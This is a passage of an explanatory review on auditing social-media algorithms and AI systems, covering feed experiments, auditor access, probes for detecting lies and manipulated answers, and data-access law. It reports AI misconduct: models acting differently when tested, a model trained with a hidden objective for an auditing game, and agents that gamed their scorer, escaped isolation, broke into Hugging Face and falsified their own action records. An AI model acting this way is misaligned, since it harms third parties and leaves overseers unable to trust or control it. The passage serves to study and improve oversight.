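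The researchers equate each effect with at least three years of growing hostility between American parties. This makes the effects sound more lasting than the evidence supports, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment. The experiment also changed how angry and sad participants felt while scrolling, but the final survey found no effect on emotions.

Of the 5,626 people who started the screening task, 22% completed the study. Many had unsuitable devices or browsers, and the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content. The results apply to Democrats and Republicans who see politics on X and were willing to use it on a computer.

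### Switching the algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took the algorithmic feed away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use a randomly assigned one. In summer 2023, 4,965 Americans used their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

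Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. People who gave it up moved 0.02 standard deviations in the same conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. Neither switch affected affective polarisation.

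The researchers attribute this result to the algorithm's effect on whom people follow. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Facebook users had likewise built their networks with the algorithm on, which could explain why switching it off in 2020 had no effect on their attitudes.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. They had chosen it themselves, and they were older and more educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who reject an algorithm may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

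### Five new algorithms for six months

For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues held a competition for feed algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents. They chose three entries and added two of their own, then used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each of 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to a control group.

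Across all five algorithms, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The researchers' polarisation index, which also measures whether people would be comfortable with friends from the other party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Only two of the algorithms had clear effects individually. One added news from reliable sources, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones.

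The effect is tiny and could still be due to chance. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. All five algorithms reduced polarisation, but the researchers compared them all with the same control group. If that group became more hostile by chance, every algorithm would appear to reduce polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues' earlier result makes a real effect more likely.

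The experiment also measured how such changes might hurt a company's business. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially with the algorithm that added news.

| Experiment | Platform | People | Length of change | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
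| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 7 days | About 2 degrees in either direction |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | 9,386 | 6 months | 1.5 degrees less |

*Four experiments on real users' feeds. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the opposing party.*

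These results conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of at least 0.12 standard deviations, more than four times the effect that Stray and colleagues found. They also demoted posts from like-minded sources whether they were holiday photographs or political insults, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts.

### Testing the algorithm and its users together

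An audit with simulated users tests an algorithm, while a feed experiment mainly tests how people respond to changes in their feeds. *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), by Michelle Lam and colleagues, proposed studying both the algorithm and its users in one study. A sociotechnical audit records what an algorithm shows real users, then changes what they see and measures how they respond.

Lam's team ran an experiment on targeted advertising, which advertisers pay for because they expect it to work better than untargeted advertising. For a week, a browser extension recorded the adverts that websites showed to 244 paid participants. The researchers then paired the participants at random and, for the second week, showed each person the adverts targeted at their partner instead of their own.

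Participants responded better to the adverts targeted at them. But after a week they had started to get used to their partner's adverts, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of targeting comes from familiarity. A week is too short to know whether the preference for targeted adverts would have disappeared. Simulated users could have shown that different profiles get different adverts, but not whether the difference matters to people.

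Few teams have repeated the design, and cost is a likely reason. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) notes that involving many real users takes a lot of time and money, and proposes using detailed simulated users instead.

### Agreement with simulated users

Studies with real and simulated users have both found a larger share of conservative posts in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. On real users' accounts, Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Morosini's team found a similar increase with language models acting as users. The two teams classified posts differently and worked more than a year apart, but both found an increase, which makes it less likely that the simulated users' odd behaviour produced the result.

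The evidence on user choice is also consistent across YouTube and Google. Bots that followed YouTube's recommendations saw less partisan content than the people they copied, and the links that real Google users followed were more partisan than the ones Google showed them.

The findings seem to conflict most on harm. The simulated users on X also saw more toxic posts in the algorithmic feed, which might make people more hostile, but Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation when real people switched to it. Both findings can be true, because toxic posts made up only about 5% of the simulated users' algorithmic feed, and many people may scroll past them. An auditor who measures only the feed should therefore be careful about claiming that it harms its users.

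### Phones, friends and time

Browser extensions miss most social media use, which happens in phone apps. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, participants could still see the usual feed on their phones, so the measured effect is probably smaller than if the feed had changed there too. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a browser, which avoids the problem if they comply but makes their use of X less typical.

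Volunteers can consent only for themselves, but their feeds also contain posts from friends who never agreed to take part, perhaps written for a small private group. Chatbot conversations raise the same problem, since people ask for advice about partners, colleagues and children. The Observatory's rules limit who can see such material, but the people in it usually won't know it has been collected.

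Even six months is short compared with the years that people spend on a platform. Stray and colleagues also took their last survey while the new algorithms were still running, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. An experiment on a few thousand people also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. If a platform demoted hostile posts for all its users, politicians and influencers might write fewer of them, and the effect could be larger, but only the platform can run that experiment.

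## Evidence from inside the system and how much access an auditor needs

Simulated users, volunteers' records and feed experiments all depend on what a system shows the outside world. An auditor who could also examine the model itself, or the company's files about it, might learn why it behaves as it does and find faults that no outside test triggered. Researchers and companies disagree about how much of this access an audit requires.

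Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. An auditor with only black-box access cannot try every input and has to guess which ones might expose a fault, and some faults appear only after a rare phrase or a slight change to an image. With the model's weights, the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use those calculations to search for an input that makes the system fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Developers train language models not to give harmful answers, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo that training and may reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss.

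One of their examples is a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can search conversations for signs of pandering, but finding none is weak evidence about conversations nobody tried. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user comes across as liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting to the user's politics, since it would first have to detect them. The classifier may also fail because it is too weak, so its failure is stronger evidence than finding no pandering in conversations, but not proof.

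Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests, which they call "outside-the-box" access. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child abuse imagery that others had overlooked. Querying a finished model would be a poor way to find such material.

Companies object that deeper access exposes trade secrets and private data. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which seldom reveals what a trained model will do, but most of the techniques Casper's group describes need access to the model's weights and the ability to run experiments on them.

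Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They point out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and works for any kind of model. It still poses some risk to the company, since people have used ordinary queries to extract training data from language models and to train cheaper imitations of them.

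Anthropic researchers tested the value of access in a 2025 auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and it failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast as evidence on access. The evidence is thin, because a single team can fail for many reasons. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from their success alone which of the two a company should hand over.

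### When the auditor gets special answers

Cen and Alur say the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. Audit manipulation occurs when the company or the system gives the auditor different answers. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if its developer didn't instruct it to.

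In a hypothetical example, an auditor sends a lender 200 loan applications, 100 from men and 100 from women. The lender's model would approve 60 of the men and 40 of the women. To hide the gap, the lender changes 20 of the women's rejections to approvals before replying. The auditor counts 60 approvals in each group, and no single decision looks wrong because the lender chose women who had only just missed the threshold.

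The auditor could expose the false answers by comparing them with the lender's real decisions on some of the applications. Since one answer in ten is false, checking 30 randomly chosen applications would give at least a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of catching at least one false answer. The check works because a lender's model should give the same application the same decision every time. Genuine answers from a personalised feed can vary, so a mismatch there proves much less.

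A company can give an auditor special answers only if it recognises the auditor. Simulated users and volunteers offer some protection against this because they look like ordinary customers. An official auditor who logs in through an account the company created for the audit has no such protection.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor with limited access could compensate with other resources. They varied the level of access, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's own analysis tool. This tool is a probe, a neural network trained on examples with known answers. For instance, it might take a question and a chatbot's reply and estimate the probability that the reply is a lie. The researchers use "compute" to mean the number of parameters in the probe, not computer time.

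Their method has four steps:

1. Choose an audit task and a measure of how well the auditor does it.
2. Train a probe with one combination of resources, such as outputs only, 100 queries and 2,000 parameters, and score it on cases it has not seen.
3. Repeat this for every combination, trying several probe designs and keeping the best score.
4. Connect the combinations that score equally well.

On a chart with queries on one axis and access on the other, the connected points form curves of equal audit quality. Where a curve slopes, an auditor with less access can reach the same quality by sending more queries. Where it runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve quality. The curves show the minimum an auditor can achieve, because a better probe might beat the best score at any point.

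#### Measuring a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, as in the lender example. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding a gap in some and penalising it in others so that the gaps varied widely. Probes then estimated each classifier's gap using between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

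Larger probes reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. With the larger probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, which even a black-box auditor can see. If a classifier gives a positive output for half of each group, the standard error of a simple comparison is 50 points with two queries per group and 10 points with 50. The probes can do better than this because they have learned from other classifiers, but they also lack information when queries are few.

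#### Detecting manipulated answers

For the second task, the researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different one. It chose the nearest input that got the opposite answer with similar confidence, so the false response looked plausible.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

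With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the probes stayed at about 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries. A "yes" alone does not reveal the input that produced it, so to detect a false one, a probe would have to learn the model itself well enough to predict the correct output.

The probe's performance depended on how much of the model it had access to. The model's raw score, from which the model derives its yes-or-no prediction, raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Among the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, the one closest to the output added another 0.06, and the middle one added almost nothing. The layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Extra queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

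With full access, these gains bring the average to about 0.69, well short of reliable detection. That average includes probes with very few queries or parameters, and the best probes did better. The simulated developer was also fairly careless, because it handed over genuine internal values for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that forging many layers would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried. Their auditor also could not check answers against the decisions real customers received, which in the lender example would expose the fraud without any access to the model.

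#### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which a user asks whether a statement is true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions.

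| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

*Average AUROC for detecting lies, from Goyal and colleagues.*

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than an auditor with no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, so an auditor who already had one layer would gain little from the rest. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model on which deeper layers kept helping. An access rule based on Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

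The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a model denied knowing something when the user had announced a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing in that second setting (0.49 and 0.47). More training data usually made the problem with new kinds of lies slightly worse.

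The probes may have learned to detect that a model has been told to lie, rather than that it is lying, because the hidden instructions affect the internal values that the probe uses as input. On Llama, performance dropped least in a game where the instructions could also tell the model to lie, which fits this explanation. An auditor cannot expect a company's model to lie for the same reason as the training examples, so a score of 0.98 in the laboratory is weak evidence of how many real lies a probe would catch.

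#### How far the results reach

Two of the three tests, on fairness and manipulation, used synthetic classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters each. The largest fairness probe had 200,000 parameters, over 200 times as many as the models it examined. An auditor of a commercial language model could never use a probe that much larger than the model, so the finding that a larger probe can help more than extra access may not hold for such models.

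The probes were also trained on more than 1,000 other classifiers whose fairness gaps or false answers the researchers already knew. An auditor of a hiring tool or a credit model has no such collection and would have to build one, perhaps by training imitations of the target system. The charts of level curves also make the results look slightly better than they are, because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data.

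The access an auditor needs depends on the question, and this is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere. A regulator comparing a lender's approval rates for men and women can learn more from thousands of extra queries than from the model's activations. But if the regulator suspects the lender is faking its replies, more queries through the same account won't help. The regulator would need internal evidence or genuine decisions from another source.

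### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Outsiders could see signs of a break-in, but only OpenAI had records of what the agents wrote while planning it.

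OpenAI gave three investigators access to those records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
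| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance, one of them at OpenAI's request |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Main model involved | No access, which OpenAI said was also true of its own researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

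*Terms of the investigation, from METR.*

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as set. In their written reasoning, they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked rather than to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. The counts are more certain than the motives, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions.

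OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen this way would tend to exaggerate how many agents took part. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, including some they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Any auditor who relies on a company's records needs a completeness check like this.

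In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The investigators found only small and obvious falsifications, but could not rule out subtler ones. Internal evidence can therefore be manipulated too, even when the company hands it over honestly.

Because there was so much text to read, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for the analysis. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it could tell.

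OpenAI withheld details of how the main model was trained and used, and limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased others and stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The scope was a more serious limit, because the seven questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned remedies would work. The scope also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it gives little help in judging whether OpenAI had been careless.

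METR's investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Goyal and colleagues cite the same investigation as a sign that auditors still have too little authority, because it was the only external one. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has said that a full investigation would also trace the causes back to training and could take weeks or months.

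### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have promised longer-lasting access for evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff, whereas an outside evaluator who arrives after an incident sees only the records that survive. Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and added a team from METR in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

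The companies still influence what such evaluators can publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to stop anyone from evaluating two companies at once. The second would protect secrets, but evaluators would find it harder to compare companies and could more easily become dependent on one.

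Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose that large cuts had been made.

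A report can reach independent conclusions that readers cannot check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removals and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, which they would not know if the cuts had been undisclosed.

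Money is another problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it another reason not to alarm them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building.

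Independent outsiders choose their own targets and questions, nobody at the company edits their results, and other teams can repeat their tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But outsiders could not have learned why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they can rarely study a model before its release.

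Outsiders and embedded evaluators can check each other's evidence. If outsiders collect the answers that ordinary users get, an embedded evaluator can look for the same answers in the company's logs. A mismatch would suggest that the company had treated one of them differently, which neither could easily discover alone.

### Running queries without taking data away

Companies' fear of leaks would matter less if auditors could examine a system without being able to copy it. The National Internet Observatory already protects browsing records this way by having researchers analyse them on its computers. Casper and colleagues describe similar arrangements for AI models.

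A research API can let an auditor run almost any experiment on a model's internals while the weights stay on the company's server. Another approach gives the auditor a mock version of the model and data to practise on. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. The lender supplies invented customer records in the same format as the real ones, and a dummy model that works the same way. The auditor uses these to write and correct the test, then submits it to run on the real system and receives only the results, so no real customer's file leaves the lender.

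Results can also leak secrets, because an auditor who obtained certain combinations of weights and activations could reconstruct parts of the model, even if each request looked harmless. Somebody therefore has to decide which requests to allow. If the company decides alone, it can refuse an embarrassing test by calling it a security risk. Casper and colleagues propose a procedure in which the company can object to a request and have the dispute adjudicated.

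Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. More sensitive industries offer precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish misuse. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies already share secrets with employees whom competitors regularly try to recruit, so auditors under similar rules might pose no greater risk. They concede that, without legal support, companies may find such rules harder to enforce against auditors than against employees.

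These arrangements protect the company better than the auditor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that auditors also have secrets, especially the questions they plan to ask. If the tests run on the company's server, the company may be able to read them and prepare better answers for the next audit. A facility run by a neutral body could keep both the model and the tests confidential, but the company would have to trust that body with the model's weights.

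An auditor in any secure facility also needs to know that the model there is the one the public uses. Meta, for example, entered a different version of its model in Chatbot Arena from the one it released. The auditor can send the same questions to the facility's copy and to an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. Language models often give varied answers to the same question, so the auditor has to ask each question many times and use repeated runs of the facility's copy as a control. The comparison also has to allow for the search tools and filters that a company adds to its public product.

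## Platforms' own data and the legal position of researchers

Companies that give researchers access voluntarily can also withdraw it. For years Twitter gave academics free access to its data through a research API, and Meta offered CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Twitter, now called X, ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X sold access instead, charging at least $5,000 a month for its "Pro" tier (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). Meta replaced CrowdTangle with its Content Library, which researchers have to apply to use.

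Researchers who lost this access can still collect data without permission, which carries legal risks. In the EU, they can also use a law that requires the largest platforms to provide data.

### The legal risk of testing from outside

The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. Prosecutors sometimes argued that anyone who violated a website's terms of service broke this law. Most platforms' terms forbid fake accounts and scraping, so on this reading researchers could go to prison for running an audit with simulated users.

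Christian Sandvig, who had warned of this danger in 2014, sued the US government in 2016 with three other academics and a media company. Two of the academics, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to create fake job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the rankings discriminated by race or gender. In March 2020 the judge in *Sandvig v. Barr* held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. The Act therefore did not prohibit the plan, and the judge dismissed the case as moot.

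The US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. A police officer in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database, which he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The court ruled by six votes to three that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, regardless of their motive. The ruling still stands and makes it much harder to prosecute a researcher merely for breaching a platform's terms. But the court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier, such as a password.

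Platforms can also sue researchers for breach of contract. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech and disinformation. X claimed that the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute and three other organisations had supported the group in court, arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*).

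The ruling gives researchers limited protection. The judge decided only that X could not use a contract claim to recover what it lost when advertisers reacted to critical reports, not that scraping is allowed. The ruling does not settle whether a platform could recover the cost of the scraping itself.

A platform can also stop research without going to court. Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers stop collecting data, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. It said it was protecting users' privacy, as an earlier settlement with the FTC required. The FTC replied publicly that the settlement did not rule out good-faith research. Facebook never sued, so no judge ruled on the dispute, and none of the US rulings would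 have required it to restore the accounts.

European researchers have had similar trouble. Marsh and Seiling recall that Facebook threatened the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch in 2021. In spring 2025 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers, most of them in the EU, and 43% named legal, personal or safety repercussions as a possible barrier to research on large platforms (*Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025).

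### A safe harbour for testing AI

Developers' terms create the same problem for people who test AI models. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it to, and most developers forbid such requests. The developer may then close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue testers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow certain rules, such as reporting serious flaws to the company before publishing them. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

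Criminals could pretend to be researchers. This matters little for the promise not to sue, because a court can look at what someone did, but it matters more for account access, because a company that sees a stream of requests about explosives has to decide quickly whether to block the account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet testers in advance.

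A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as X and Meta withdrew access to their data, so a law would protect testers better. US authorities have offered only partial help. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI testers from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought companies' control of their own platforms was the real obstacle.

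### Two kinds of data under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, wherever the researchers live. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or minors.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the procedure for requesting platform data depends on whether the data are already public. For example, a researcher who wants to know which public posts mention a candidate can ask the platform directly under Article 40(12). To find out which users the platform recommended those posts to, the researcher has to apply under Article 40(4) to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces the DSA.

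| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Other data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts, comments, numbers of likes | Viewing histories, results of in-house experiments, moderation records |
| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, with or without an institution | Only researchers at a research organisation, which can include some nonprofits |
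| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the coordinator can extend |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

*The two routes to platform data, from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, Coimisiún na Meán, and Marsh and Seiling.*

In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services covered, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services. Researchers can therefore use Article 40 to request data about how people use a chatbot, which outside tests cannot supply.

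### Applying for data that are not public

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) and Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* describe the application procedure under Article 40(4).

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform. They can send it to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. For 15 of the 25 services on the Commission's list in 2025, that was Ireland.
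2. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests and have disclosed their funding. They also have to show that they can keep the data secure, that they need all the data for the whole period requested, and that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or a platform's measures against them. Finally, they must commit to publishing the results free of charge.
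3. The coordinator in the researchers' country can give an opinion, but the one in the platform's country decides.
4. If that coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request". This specifies the data, the date from which the platform must provide them and the means of access. The researchers may receive a copy or have to work in a secure environment from which they cannot remove anything.
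5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It can propose mediation, but the coordinator does not have to take part and keeps the final say.

Under the rules, a platform cannot refuse access just because the data are commercially valuable, but commercial concerns can justify changing how researchers get the data, for instance by requiring a secure environment. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish process, notes that a platform could also challenge the whole request in an appeal under Irish broadcasting law. Even a successful applicant might therefore wait a long time for data.

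Even after approval, researchers may not show the data to peer reviewers or to colleagues outside the application, and they must apply again to use the same data for a second project. These limits protect users, but they also mean that others can check the results only if they apply for the same data and get it.

### No known approvals

Researchers have applied for data under Article 40(4) far less than they had planned. In the Irish regulator's survey, 103 of the 116 respondents expected to submit a total of 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, more than six months after the portal opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of what these respondents alone had planned for the first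 six months. Lack of funding is a likely reason, since 58% of respondents named it as a barrier and only 16% had full funding in place.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), summarising a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that none of the applications had succeeded by mid-September 2026. Nobody appears to have reported an approval since then. Coordinators must publish an overview of each reasoned request on the portal, so any approval should soon become public.

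In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one of the first refusals. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably supply, posts that users had reported, and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish coordinator refused the request in February 2026.

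The application failed on five of seven grounds. The team's members worked full time at universities, but the team had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers because it had sent documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. It also had not adequately shown that it was independent of commercial interests, that it could keep the data secure, that it needed all the data for the periods requested, or what it would publish without exposing personal information.

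Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application like a request for research funding, whereas the regulator needs a legal case that can survive a challenge in court. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance, so later applicants may do better. Still, two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so they knew more about it than most researchers would.

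### Public data from X and TikTok

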